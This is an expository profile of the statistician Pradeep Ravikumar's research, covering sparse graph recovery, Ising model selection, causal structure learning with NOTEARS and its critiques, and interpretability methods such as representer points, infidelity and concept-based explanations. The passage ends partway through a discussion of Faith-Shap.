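# Pradeep Ravikumar: from high-dimensional statistics to interpretability at Carnegie Mellon

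## Career, training and collaborators

Pradeep Ravikumar is a professor in the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and co-editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), one of the main journals in its field. He works where machine learning and statistics overlap. His papers range from gene networks to the inner workings of language models, but most are about when one can recover hidden structure from data, such as a graph, a short list of variables that matter, or a set of unmeasured causes. Many of the papers propose a method for finding this structure and prove that the method works under stated conditions.

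A handful of ideas come up again and again in this work, and each has a simple example.

Data are *high-dimensional* when there are more unknown parameters than observations, or nearly as many. Such data are common in genetics. Gene-expression studies measure tens of thousands of genes at once, as Ravikumar and his co-authors point out in *A Review of Multivariate Distributions for Count Data Derived from the Poisson* (Inouye, Yang and colleagues, 2016). If a study measures 20,000 genes in 200 patients, and any two genes might be linked, there are about 200 million possible links, or a million for every patient. Without further assumptions, a huge number of different networks would fit the measurements equally well.

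The usual further assumption is *sparsity*, meaning that nearly all of the unknowns are zero. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 blood samples is infected. A laboratory can number the samples from 0 to 999, write each number in ten binary digits, and mix ten pools, one for each digit, adding a sample to a pool whenever the matching digit is 1. Only the pools containing the infected sample test positive, so the ten results give its number in binary, and the laboratory needs ten tests instead of 1,000. If two samples are infected, the results can give the number of a third, healthy one, and the laboratory cannot tell from the results that this has happened. Theorems about sparse recovery can likewise allow enormous savings in data, but they depend on an assumption that may be impossible to check from the data.

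A *graphical model* is a probability distribution whose dependencies form a graph, with the variables as nodes. The missing edges matter most. If three counties, A, B and C, lie in a row and crime spills over only between neighbours, crime counts in A and C will rise and fall together, and a table of correlations would show a link. But once the count in B is known, the count in A carries no extra information about C, so the graph has edges between A and B and between B and C, but none between A and C. An undirected model of this kind is called a *Markov random field*, and each variable in it depends directly only on its neighbours.

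A *latent variable* affects the data without appearing in them. Inouye and colleagues describe an old construction that illustrates this. Let y₁ and y₂ be the numbers of local crimes in two counties, and let z be the number of crimes by a gang that always strikes both at once. All three are independent and follow Poisson distributions, the standard model for counts, with means λ₁, λ₂ and λ₀. The police record only the totals, x₁ = y₁ + z and x₂ = y₂ + z. Although z is latent, it makes the two totals covary, with covariance λ₀.

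That trace makes the model *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data would fix the hidden quantities. The average of x₁ gives λ₁ + λ₀, the average of x₂ gives λ₂ + λ₀, and the covariance gives λ₀ alone, so simple subtraction yields all three. Now suppose that only the first county keeps records. Its average still gives λ₁ + λ₀, but a thousand years of records could not distinguish three local crimes and two gang crimes a month from four and one. High-dimensional problems are hard because data are scarce, and more data would help. When a model is not identifiable, more data of the same kind do not help at all. (In many models identifiability can hold only up to harmless changes, such as swapping the names of two hidden causes.)

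A *copula* is a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one. The copula is unique for continuous variables, but for counts several copulas can produce the same joint distribution. Inouye and colleagues report that Genest and Nešlehová warned in 2007 against interpreting dependencies through copulas fitted to counts for this reason, while others have since argued that the practical consequences are minor.

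### Pittsburgh and Berkeley

Ravikumar's early interest in neuroscience and psychology led him to artificial intelligence and then to the mathematics of learning from data, according to *Inferring dependencies and associations to create algorithms that learn from experience*, a Benefunder profile from his years in Texas. He went to Carnegie Mellon for his doctorate.

His first papers there were on record linkage, the problem of deciding whether two differently spelled database entries refer to the same person. *Publications*, a list kept by the computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin, includes several from 2003 to 2005 with William Cohen and the statistician Stephen Fienberg. They compared ways of measuring how similar two names are and developed a protocol for computing this similarity securely. In 2004 Ravikumar and Cohen built a graphical model for record linkage.

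As a student, he worked mainly with his adviser, John Lafferty. Between 2004 and 2006 the two published several papers on approximate calculation in Markov random fields, where exact answers take far too long to compute for large graphs. With Han Liu and Larry Wasserman they also developed sparse additive models, which relate each relevant variable to the outcome by a smooth curve rather than a straight line and exclude most variables.

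Ravikumar received his PhD from Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science in 2007. His thesis, *Approximate Inference, Structure Learning and Feature Estimation in Markov Random Fields*, addresses the three tasks named in its title. Inference means computing probabilities when the graph and its parameters are known. Structure learning means finding the edges from data. Feature estimation means learning the functions that describe how neighbouring variables interact. The thesis won honorable mentions for the ACM SIGKDD Dissertation Award, given for work on data mining, and the School of Computer Science's Distinguished Dissertation Award. He also held a Siebel Scholarship that year.

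He was then a postdoctoral researcher in the statistics department at the University of California, Berkeley, through 2009, working with Martin Wainwright and Bin Yu. He and Wainwright had already written with Lafferty in 2006 on recovering a graph of binary variables, research that grew into their Ising model paper. At Berkeley he, Wainwright and Yu turned to graphs of continuous variables and, with Sahand Negahban, to a general theory of M-estimators, estimates that minimise a loss over the data. He also returned to studying the brain in a separate project with Yu and the neuroscientist Jack Gallant. They used sparse models to predict how the primary visual cortex responds to natural photographs, as measured in a brain scanner, and later to infer the images from the responses.

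### Austin

Ravikumar became an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, where he directed a laboratory for statistical learning. The laboratory aimed to draw conclusions from data "reliably with limited computation and limited data" (UTCS, *Statistical Learning*). Its two main tools were graphical models and high-dimensional statistics, and his first large grant, a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation, funded work to combine them. *Pradeep Ravikumar Selected for NSF CAREER Award* (Norman, 2012) describes the project as a "neat" framework for statistical machine learning. The award, which is given to promising young faculty, provided $450,000 over five years. The department announced it on 28 February 2012, although Benefunder dates it to 2013.

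In July 2012 UTCS announced that Ravikumar was part of a team from Texas, Boston University and Harvard that had won one of that year's 23 multi-university research awards from the Department of Defense. In 2013 he was program chair of AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. The next year the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation made him one of 126 early-career fellows in the United States and Canada, according to UTCS's *Ravikumar Named Alfred P. Sloan Research Fellow* (2014). He was also associate director of the university's Center for Big Data Analytics.

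His closest collaborator in these years was Inderjit Dhillon, a specialist in large-scale computation. They wrote more than two dozen papers together between 2011 and 2017, many about making statistical methods fast enough to use. In 2013 a team including Dhillon, Ravikumar and Cho-Jui Hsieh published an algorithm that could estimate a sparse graph over a million continuous variables.

Eunho Yang, one of Ravikumar's doctoral students, worked with him on a different limitation. The standard graphical models handled either continuous measurements that follow a bell curve or variables with a few categories. Counts, such as those of words in a document or gene fragments in a sequencing machine, fit neither description well. To build graphs for other kinds of data, Yang and Ravikumar worked with Genevera Allen of Rice University and Baylor College of Medicine, and with Zhandong Liu. They chose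 a familiar distribution for each variable given all the others, then worked out which joint distribution is consistent with all of those choices. In the Poisson case, each count follows a Poisson distribution once its neighbours are known, and the logarithm of its mean is a constant plus a weighted sum of the neighbours' counts, where a weight of zero means that the graph has no edge between the two variables.

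This approach avoids a serious problem with the older model, which links counts through shared events. Those events can only raise counts together, so the model can't represent negative dependencies. Inouye and colleagues note that real data have them. For example, a document containing the word "art" is less likely to contain "probability". The older model also becomes unmanageable when every group of variables can have its own shared source of events. Ten variables then need 1,023 independent Poisson sources, and a vocabulary of a thousand words needs about 10^301. A graph over the same thousand words has just under half a million possible edges, most of which are absent if the graph is sparse.

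The plain Poisson graphical model permits only negative dependencies between counts, because if two counts can grow without limit and each raises the other, the probabilities no longer add up to a finite total. In much of its later work on counts, the group looked for a way around this restriction. In 2016, David Inouye, working with Ravikumar and Dhillon, published a family of "square root" models that also permits positive dependencies.

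The two main applications Ravikumar had in mind at the time were mapping how mutations in one gene affect the activity of thousands of others in cancer, and using several kinds of brain scan to trace connections between brain regions, including in people on the autism spectrum. Benefunder describes both projects as ongoing and reports no results.

### Back at Carnegie Mellon

Ravikumar had returned to Carnegie Mellon by the end of 2016. A version of the review by Inouye and colleagues dated 28 December 2016 lists him there, and his Texas publication list runs up to that month's NIPS conference, so 2016 is the most likely year of the move. He named his Carnegie Mellon group Foundations of Statistical Machine Learning, which was close to the name he had used in Austin.

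By about 2021 he had begun to divide his team's research into "graceful AI" and "scrappy AI", according to PMWC's *Speaker Profile*, a biography for a precision-medicine conference. Graceful AI covers models that can be explained and that hold up when the data are corrupted or conditions change after training. Scrappy AI covers learning with few resources, by supplying or discovering structure and expert knowledge. At the conference, his team showed a product that fills in missing diagnosis codes in patients' electronic health records.

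The scrappy half is recognisably the Austin programme under a new name, since it too uses structure to make up for scarce data. The emphasis changed in the graceful half, which includes explaining models that someone else has already trained. That is a different task from estimating a good model, and it was not among the Austin laboratory's stated aims.

Ravikumar now leads the Statistical & Symbolic Learning (Neuro-Symbolic AI) Group. Neuro-symbolic AI is an attempt to combine neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, with explicit symbols and rules that people can read and reason with. His interests also include causal learning, according to a recent speaker biography on Sched, a conference-scheduling site. None of these descriptions includes a reason for the change of direction. The early curiosity about the mind that Benefunder mentions might be consistent with the change,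 but that account predates it and is about how he entered the field.

Ravikumar's collaborators changed along with his research subjects. Chih-Kuan Yeh worked with him on explaining the predictions of trained models, often together with Hsieh, a collaborator from the earlier work on fast algorithms. The page *Pradeep Ravikumar* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2023 paper by all three, with Andrew Bai and Neil Lin, on explaining a model through concepts that people can name. Bryon Aragam, now at the University of Chicago, has been his main collaborator on causal graphs, beginning with the NOTEARS method. Goutham Rajendran worked with Ravikumar and Aragam on recovering causal variables and concepts from raw data. ML Anthology's page *Ravikumar, Pradeep* lists Simon Buchholz, Bernhard Schölkopf and Kevin Bello among the co-authors of Ravikumar's 2024 papers. Burak Varıcı and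 Chandler Squires are more recent collaborators on causal representations.

The JMLR editorial board page lists Ravikumar as co-editor-in-chief, alongside Tong Zhang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Aragam and Hsieh are action editors, who handle individual submissions, and Bello is the production editor. Ravikumar was previously an action editor at JMLR and associate editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, a leading journal in computer vision and pattern recognition.

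He still works on the older problems. On 3 August 2025 he gave an invited talk in a session on causal discovery at the Joint Statistical Meetings (JSM), the large annual gathering of North American statisticians. JSM's page for him lists the title as "Likelihood-based differentiable structure learning". Structure learning was the second of the three tasks in his thesis.

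## Recovering graphs and sparse parameters from data

The final version of Ravikumar's student work on graphs of binary variables is *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression* (2010), written with Wainwright and Lafferty. The method is simple, and most of the paper is about proving when it works.

Suppose a political scientist has the voting record of a legislature and wants to know whose votes depend directly on whose. Code each vote as +1 or −1. The *Ising model*, which comes from the physics of magnets, gives a full set of votes x the probability

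P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ θₛₜ xₛ xₜ),

where the sum runs over the edges of the graph. If θₛₜ is positive, members s and t tend to agree, given how everyone else votes. If it is negative, they tend to disagree. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is what makes the model hard to fit. Computing it directly means adding up one term for every possible set of votes, which for 100 members is about 10³⁰ terms.

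The method never computes Z. It takes one member, r, and looks at how r votes given all the other votes. In that conditional probability Z cancels, which leaves

P(xᵣ = 1 | the rest) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 Σ θᵣₜ xₜ)).

This is a logistic regression of r's vote on everybody else's, in which only r's neighbours have nonzero coefficients. So one can fit it with an ℓ1 penalty, which sets many estimated coefficients to exactly zero, and take the members with nonzero estimates to be r's neighbours. Repeating this for every member gives the whole graph. With p nodes and fewer observations than nodes, the computing time grows as p⁴. An earlier search-based method needed about p^(d+1) steps, where d is the largest number of neighbours any node has, which makes it infeasible for d = 10.

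The regression can go wrong when some non-neighbour of r is too easy to predict from r's neighbours. The *incoherence condition* rules this out. Let S be the set of r's neighbours and Sᶜ the set of all other nodes. Let Q be the Fisher information matrix of the regression, which is a weighted covariance matrix of the other members' votes, and write Q(A, B) for its block with rows A and columns B. The condition is

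‖Q(Sᶜ, S) Q(S, S)⁻¹‖∞ ≤ 1 − α, for some α between 0 and 1.

In plainer terms, when a weighted linear regression predicts each non-neighbour's vote from the neighbours' votes, the absolute values of its coefficients must add up to a total at least α below 1. A second condition keeps the neighbours from being near-copies of one another.

If both conditions hold at every node, and the number of observations n exceeds a constant times d³ log p, then with high probability the method includes no false edges and finds every true edge whose weight is at least of order √(d log p / n). It may miss weaker edges. Because the required sample grows with the logarithm of p, going from 100 nodes to 10,000 only doubles it. Doubling the neighbour count d has a larger effect, multiplying the required sample by eight.

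The d³ factor is probably pessimistic. Ravikumar and colleagues also prove a version with d² log p, which applies when the two conditions hold for the observed data rather than the underlying distribution. In their simulations on grids and star-shaped graphs of 64, 100 and 225 nodes, the success curves for different sizes nearly coincided when n grew in proportion to d log p. The constants are pessimistic too. The proof of the d² version uses a constant of at least 10,000, which would mean more than 700,000 observations for a 100-node grid with four neighbours per node. The simulations at that size used hundreds. The theorem is therefore better read as a description of how the required sample size grows than as advice on how much data to collect.

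### Strong coupling

In *Which graphical models are difficult to learn?*, Bento and Montanari (2009) showed that incoherence marks a real limit of this method, not just a technicality that a better proof might remove. They studied Ising models in which every edge has the same positive weight θ. If θ is below some constant divided by d, the method recovers the graph. If θ is above another constant divided by d, there are graphs on which it fails with high probability, however much data one collects. These usually include random graphs in which every node has d neighbours. The failure result holds for every "reasonable" penalty, meaning one that shrinks to zero as the data grow and with which the method succeeds more than half the time on a simple star graph.

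The trouble seems to come from long-range correlation. When coupling is weak, the correlation between two nodes falls quickly with their distance in the graph. When it is strong, the whole system can align, as spins do in a magnet, and distant nodes carry much of the same information as neighbours. Bento and Montanari ran simulations on graphs of 50 nodes with four neighbours each. A small sample was enough when θ was below the threshold their theory predicted, about 0.42, but even 10,000 observations were too few above it.

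The data still determine the graph in these cases. Bento and Montanari describe a slower algorithm that tests conditional independence and works at any coupling strength. Its computing time grows as (2p)^(2d+1), so for 50 nodes with four neighbours each, it needs on the order of 10¹⁸ steps. They also point out that checking incoherence for a given graph is NP-hard in general, so even someone who knew the true graph might be unable to tell whether the guarantee applied.

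Wu, Sanghavi and Dimakis (2018) then proved in *Sparse Logistic Regression Learns All Discrete Pairwise Graphical Models* that nearly the same method works without incoherence. Their result is compatible with Bento and Montanari's because the two procedures differ slightly. Bento and Montanari's version draws an edge wherever the estimated weight is positive. When it fails, the estimated weights still converge to the true ones, but tiny false weights remain, and a single one makes the graph wrong. Wu and colleagues first prove that every estimated weight is close to the true one, then remove the false edges by discarding any edge whose estimated weight is less than half the smallest true weight.

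This repair has its own assumptions. The user must supply a lower bound η on the weight of any true edge, and an upper bound on the model's *width*, which is the largest total of absolute weights at any one node (including a term for that node's own bias). The sample size in the theorem is of order

width² × exp(12 × width) × log p / η⁴.

Raising the width from 1 to 2 multiplies the bound on sample size by about 650,000. Strong coupling is therefore no longer impossible to handle, but the guarantee requires a very large number of samples. Some of this growth is unavoidable, because a known lower bound for learning Ising models is also exponential in the width. Wu and colleagues tested their method on a diamond-shaped graph, in which two unlinked nodes share all their neighbours. The graph violates incoherence when it is large enough and its edges are strong enough, but the method still recovered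 it given enough samples.

I.i.d. binary data are a narrow case. Ravikumar's work at Austin extended the same node-by-node idea to counts and other kinds of data, using exponential-family graphical models.

### One bound for many estimators

Wu and colleagues cap the sum of the absolute coefficients, whereas the 2010 method penalises it. They suggest that a proof for the penalised version might use restricted strong convexity, one of two central ideas in *A Unified Framework for High-Dimensional Analysis of M-Estimators with Decomposable Regularizers* (2010), by Negahban, Ravikumar and colleagues.

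By then there were many separate theorems about problems such as sparse regression, regression with groups of variables, and low-rank matrix estimation. Nearly all the estimators minimised L(θ) + λR(θ), where L measures how badly the parameters θ fit the data, R is a penalty that favours simple parameters, and λ sets the balance between them. Negahban and colleagues asked what conditions L and R must satisfy for a single proof to cover all these problems.

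The requirement on R is *decomposability*. Choose a set M of parameter vectors with the assumed structure, such as all vectors whose nonzero entries lie in the first two positions. The penalty is decomposable if

R(θ + γ) = R(θ) + R(γ)

whenever θ lies in M and γ is a deviation at right angles to it. (For low-rank matrices the definition is slightly looser.) Take θ = (3, −2, 0, 0) and γ = (0, 0, 1, −1). The ℓ1 penalty on θ is 5, on γ it is 2, and on their sum it is 7, so the stray entries pay full price. The ordinary Euclidean length of θ is 3.61, and adding γ raises it only to 3.87. A penalty based on length would hardly notice the stray entries. Decomposability has a useful consequence: if λ is large enough to dominate the noise, most of the estimation error can't hide outside M. For an exactly sparse vector, the ℓ1 size of the error on the truly zero entries is at most three times its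 size on the nonzero ones.

The requirement on L is *restricted strong convexity*. To pin down θ, the loss should curve upwards as one moves away from the true value θ*. When p exceeds n it cannot do so in every direction. With 10,000 coefficients and 1,000 observations, the least-squares loss is perfectly flat in at least 9,000 directions. But the error can only point in the directions that decomposability allows, so it is enough to have curvature there:

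L(θ* + Δ) − L(θ*) − ⟨∇L(θ*), Δ⟩ ≥ κ‖Δ‖²

for every allowed error Δ and some κ > 0. The full definition includes a tolerance τ, which is zero in the exactly sparse case.

The main theorem then bounds the squared error of any solution θ̂:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ 9(λ²/κ²)Ψ² + (λ/κ)(2τ² + 4R(θ*⊥)).

Here θ*⊥ is the part of the true parameter that lies outside M, and Ψ is the largest ratio of R(u) to ‖u‖ within the structured subspace. The first term is the error from estimating the structured part, and the second is the error from the structure being only approximately right.

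The lasso, which is least squares with an ℓ1 penalty, shows how to use the bound. Suppose that only s of the p true coefficients are nonzero.

- The second term vanishes, because the true parameter lies in M and τ = 0.
- A vector with s nonzero entries has an ℓ1 norm of at most √s times its length, so Ψ² = s.
- The theorem needs λ to be at least twice the largest of p noise averages. Each average is of order σ/√n, where σ is the noise level, and the largest of p of them is of order σ√(log p / n). So λ = 4σ√(log p / n) is large enough with high probability.

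Substituting these values gives a squared error of order (σ²/κ²) × s log p / n. With s = 10, p = 10,000 and n = 1,000, the factor s log p / n is 10 × 9.21 / 1,000, or about 0.09. Without sparsity the factor is p/n = 10, and reducing it to 0.09 would take roughly 109,000 observations. These factors leave out the noise level, the curvature and a numerical constant, so 0.09 isn't itself an error. If the ten relevant coefficients were known in advance, the factor would be s/n = 0.01. Finding them among 10,000 therefore takes about nine times as much data, which seems remarkably little.

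Negahban and colleagues cite a proof that the curvature condition holds with high probability when the predictors follow a multivariate normal distribution, even a correlated one, once n exceeds a constant times s log p. The theorem requires nothing like incoherence, but it also guarantees less than the Ising theorem does. It shows that the estimate is close to the truth, but not that the nonzero entries are in the right places.

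### Graphs with arrows

Edges in an Ising model have no direction, so researchers studying cause and effect usually want a *directed acyclic graph* (DAG), in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Ruling out loops makes the search much harder. There are 25 such graphs on three variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten, and finding the best-scoring one is NP-hard.

Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, wanted to do for directed graphs what convex optimisation had done for undirected ones, where a single well-behaved formulation had led to fast solvers such as QUIC, a Newton method that Ravikumar published with Hsieh, Dhillon and Mátyás Sustik in 2014. In their model each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. A matrix W holds the weights, and the entry wᵢⱼ is nonzero when there is an arrow from i to j. They minimise the least-squares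 error plus an ℓ1 penalty on W, subject to the constraint that W contains no loops. Their contribution was to write that constraint as an equation,

h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0,

where d is now the number of variables and W∘W is W with every entry squared.

To see why this works, let B be the matrix of zeros and ones that records which arrows exist. The diagonal of Bᵏ counts the k-step routes from each variable back to itself. The matrix exponential is the sum I + B + B²/2! + B³/3! + …, so its trace is d plus a weighted count of these routes over all lengths, and it equals d exactly when there are none. Squaring the entries of W stops positive and negative weights from cancelling and makes h smooth.

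For two variables joined by arrows of weight a and b in opposite directions, h is 2 cosh(ab) − 2. If both weights are 1, h is about 1.09. Reducing one weight to 0.1 lowers h to 0.01, and removing that arrow lowers it to zero. An algorithm can therefore start with a matrix that has loops and follow the slope of h to remove them, adjusting all the arrows at once. Earlier methods typically added arrows one at a time and checked for loops at each step. The new method, NOTEARS, takes about 50 lines of Python and uses a standard numerical solver for the search.

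The problem is still hard because the constraint isn't convex. The solver is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, which may not be the best graph. On random graphs of ten variables, small enough to solve exactly, Zheng and colleagues found that NOTEARS often came very close to the optimum. On larger simulated graphs with many arrows, it clearly beat the leading greedy search. But on real measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in human immune cells, both methods' graphs needed 22 corrections to match the accepted network of 20 arrows, two more than an empty graph would have needed.

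Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, offered an explanation for the gap between simulated and real data. Suppose A causes B, with B = A + noise, and both A and the noise have variance 1, so B has variance 2. The total error is 2 for the correct arrow, A → B, and 2.5 for the reverse, so least squares picks the correct arrow. If A is recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres, its variance becomes 100, the errors become 101 and 52, and least squares picks the wrong arrow. In effect, least squares draws the arrow from the variable with less variance to the one with more.

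In typical simulations that rule happens to work, because each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds its own noise. Reisach and colleagues define *varsortability* as the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. Chance would give 0.5. In simulations modelled on the usual benchmarks, varsortability averaged above 0.94. They wrote a deliberately naive method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS. When they rescaled every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS did far worse. On the protein data, varsortability was 0.57.

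This objection is serious. The 2018 paper had cited theorems that least squares recovers the true graph, but such guarantees depend on knowing something about the noise variances, and people with real data rarely do. The objection does not affect the acyclicity function, because least squares was only the default score and the function works with any smooth one.

*Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (2024), the reply from Ravikumar's side by Deng, Bello and colleagues, accepts that the default was poor. It also reports that Ng and co-authors, in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization* (2023), doubted that varsortability explains the drop in performance and blamed the score function, but did not propose a replacement. Deng and colleagues propose using the likelihood, with a separate noise variance for each variable, and adding a penalty that levels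 off for large weights, so that it behaves more like a count of arrows than the ℓ1 penalty does.

For Gaussian data, they prove that rescaling the variables does not change the graph this score selects, and that the best-scoring graphs are the sparsest ones consistent with the independences in the data. Under faithfulness, the further assumption that no independence arises by coincidence, these graphs all belong to the true graph's *Markov equivalence class*, the set of graphs that imply the same independences. Finding a graph in this class is a more modest goal than the one NOTEARS seemed to achieve. In the example with A and B, the two possible arrows are in the same class, and the new score correctly scores them equally.

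These theorems are about the best-scoring graph, which a solver still has to find. Reisach and colleagues had already tested GOLEM, an earlier method with a likelihood score, on rescaled data, and it recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class. Deng and colleagues report that their score was robust to rescaling in experiments with standard gradient-based solvers. But the optimization problem is still nonconvex, as it was in 2018, so a solver can still stop at the wrong graph.

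## Explaining the predictions of trained models

Explanations of a model's predictions are harder to check than methods for recovering graphs, which researchers can test against the true graph, at least in simulations. If a neural network mistakes an antelope for a deer, the cause could be certain pixels, certain training photographs, or a property such as "has antlers", and there is no agreed test of which answer is right. From 2018, Ravikumar worked on this problem, often with Chih-Kuan Yeh. Their papers usually define what makes an explanation good and then derive a method from that definition.

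### Training examples

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, explained predictions by pointing to training examples. The last layer of a typical classifier takes a list of internal features, f, that the earlier layers have computed from the input, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights to get a score for each class. Suppose that training put an ℓ2 penalty on these weights (a cost on the sum of their squares) and ended at a stationary point, where the slope of the penalised loss is zero. Then the scores for a test input xₜ are exactly

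Φ(xₜ) = Σ αᵢ (fᵢ · fₜ), with αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) ∂Lᵢ/∂Φ(xᵢ).

The sum runs over the n training examples, Lᵢ is the loss on example i, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The proof is short. At a stationary point, the gradient of the penalty cancels the average gradient of the examples' losses, so the weights are a weighted sum of the examples' features. Multiplying that sum by fₜ gives the formula.

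With the usual cross-entropy loss, αᵢ for a given class is proportional to the correct answer (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. A photograph labelled "antelope" therefore raises the antelope score of images with similar features, and a similar photograph with a different label lowers it.

To test the weights, Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the training labels and trained a classifier to tell cars from horses, which reached a test accuracy of 55%. A simulated user then inspected the training examples in order of weight, corrected the wrong labels and retrained the model. Using the weights found as many wrong labels as influence functions, an established method that estimates how the loss would change if one training example counted for more, and led to higher test accuracy. It was also much faster on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, where it took 0.1 seconds per test image after a one-off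 adjustment of seven seconds, against 267 seconds for influence functions.

In the same paper, a network misclassified 15 of 181 antelope photographs, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that most lowered the antelope score. Each contained antelopes but was labeled as another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant. This diagnosis is useful because it suggests cleaning up those labels or allowing several labels per image.

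Many trained networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. For these, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer with the penalty while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. The more basic limit is that the method uses only the final layer's representation, as the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out. A training photograph also helps shape the earlier layers, which the formula takes as given. A large weight therefore doesn't mean that deleting the photograph and retraining would change the prediction much.

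### Testing an attribution

A more common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a way to grade attributions without asking people whether they look plausible. An attribution Φ implies a prediction: if the input x changes by I, the output should change by I · Φ. *Infidelity* is the expected squared error of that prediction,

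INFD(Φ, f, x) = E[(I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where f is the model and the average is over a chosen distribution of perturbations I.

Suppose a lender's model gives a score of 6 to applicants who have both a job and a bank account, and 0 to everyone else. In symbols, f = 6x₁x₂, and an applicant with both has x₁ = x₂ = 1. A perturbation removes the job, the account or both, with equal probability. The score drops by 6 in every case.

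| Attribution (job, account) | Predicted drop: no job | Predicted drop: no account | Predicted drop: neither | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6), the gradient | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| (3, 3), an equal split | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| (4, 4), the best possible | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

No attribution is right in all three cases, because two numbers can't describe a model in which the features matter only together. The ranking also depends on the perturbation. The gradient is perfect if the perturbation always removes exactly one feature, but if it always removes both, any two scores that add up to 6 are perfect, including 100 and −94.

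Yeh and colleagues use this dependence to prove that several well-known attributions each minimise infidelity for some choice of perturbation. Differences between these methods can therefore be understood as different choices about which changes to the input matter. The main limit of the definition is that it does not specify which changes those are.

They tested the measure on 16 people, using images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One model relied on the picture and another on the caption, and the participants had to work out from an attribution which half the model was using. They were right 88% of the time with the attribution that minimised infidelity, and 47% to 53% of the time with three gradient-based ones, about the same as guessing. The gap is large, but the test favoured the first attribution, because the perturbation used removed the left or right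 half of the image, exactly the distinction that participants had to make.

The paper's other measure, *sensitivity*, is the largest change in the attribution when the input moves by at most a small distance. Low sensitivity alone does not show that an attribution is good, since an attribution that is the same for every input has zero sensitivity, so the measure is more useful alongside infidelity. Averaging an attribution over nearby inputs often lowers both. For gradients on images of handwritten digits, it cut sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

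### Concepts

Scores for single pixels may mean little to a person even when they are accurate. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, worked instead with concepts, such as a texture or the shape of an animal's head, and asked whether a given set of them is enough to account for what a model does. Their *completeness score* is

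η = (accuracy from the concepts alone − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance).

To compute the first term, one keeps only scores for how strongly each part of an input matches each concept. A small trained network turns these scores back into internal activations, and the rest of the original model makes its prediction from them.

The score applies to the whole set of concepts because some concepts are informative only in combination. Suppose a model outputs whether the number of heads in ten coin tosses is odd. Knowing nine of the tosses doesn't help predict the output, so their completeness is 0, and adding the tenth raises it to 1. A method that scores concepts one at a time could miss all ten.

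Yeh and colleagues also search for a set of concepts with a high completeness score. In one test, they generated images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. Twenty participants looked at the image patches closest to each discovered concept and named the shape the patches had in common. They identified an average of five shapes with the new method, compared with 2.75 to 3.9 with four alternatives. On film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 for a model with 90% accuracy. If chance accuracy is 50%, predictions from the concepts alone are about 89% accurate.

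A high score shows that the concepts contain enough information to get the labels right. It doesn't quite show that the model uses them, because the small network in the middle is trained to predict the labels from the concepts. Yeh and colleagues also note that a complete set of concepts may make no sense to people.

Each concept in that paper is a single direction in the model's activation space. So is each concept in TCAV, the standard earlier method, which measures how the output changes along the direction. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, dropped this assumption. Take a model with one internal activation x, a concept c = x² and an output y = 3x². Raising the concept by one unit always raises the output by 3. But increasing x raises the output at x = 2 and lowers it at x = −2, so a fixed direction gives opposite answers in the two places. Concept Gradient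 divides the slope of the output by the slope of the concept, which is 12/4 at x = 2 and −12/−4 at x = −2, or 3 both times. With many activations the formula becomes

CG(x) = ∇g(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖²,

where g is a network that predicts the concept, usually a fine-tuned copy of the original model.

Bai and colleagues tested Concept Gradient on photographs of 200 bird classes with 112 labelled attributes, such as bill shape and eye colour. On one network, the 30 attributes it ranked highest included 98% of those the bird had, compared with 73% for TCAV. A version of the formula that handles all the concepts jointly found only 31%, so they recommend treating each concept separately. This benchmark counts an attribute as important whenever the bird has it, whether or not the network relied on it. The results also depend on which layer supplies the activations, and they leave removing that dependence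 to future work.

### Interactions between features

One score per feature can be too few, as the lender's model showed, so *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) also scores groups of features. It builds on the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. When the rule is applied to a model, the features are the players, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to v over all orders in which the features could arrive. In the lender's model, a job adds nothing if it arrives first and 6 if it arrives second, so its value is 3.

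The Shapley value is the only attribution to single features that satisfies four axioms:

- *Linearity*: if v is a weighted sum of two games, its scores are the same weighted sum of the two games' scores.
- *Symmetry*: features that always contribute equally get equal scores.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to v with all features present minus v with none.

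Scores of 3 and 3 don't show that a job and an account each have no effect alone. If the pair can have its own score, the natural scores are 0 for the job, 0 for the account and 6 for the pair. But once groups have scores, the corresponding axioms no longer determine a unique set of scores. Earlier proposals restored uniqueness by adding an axiom, and some gave up efficiency.

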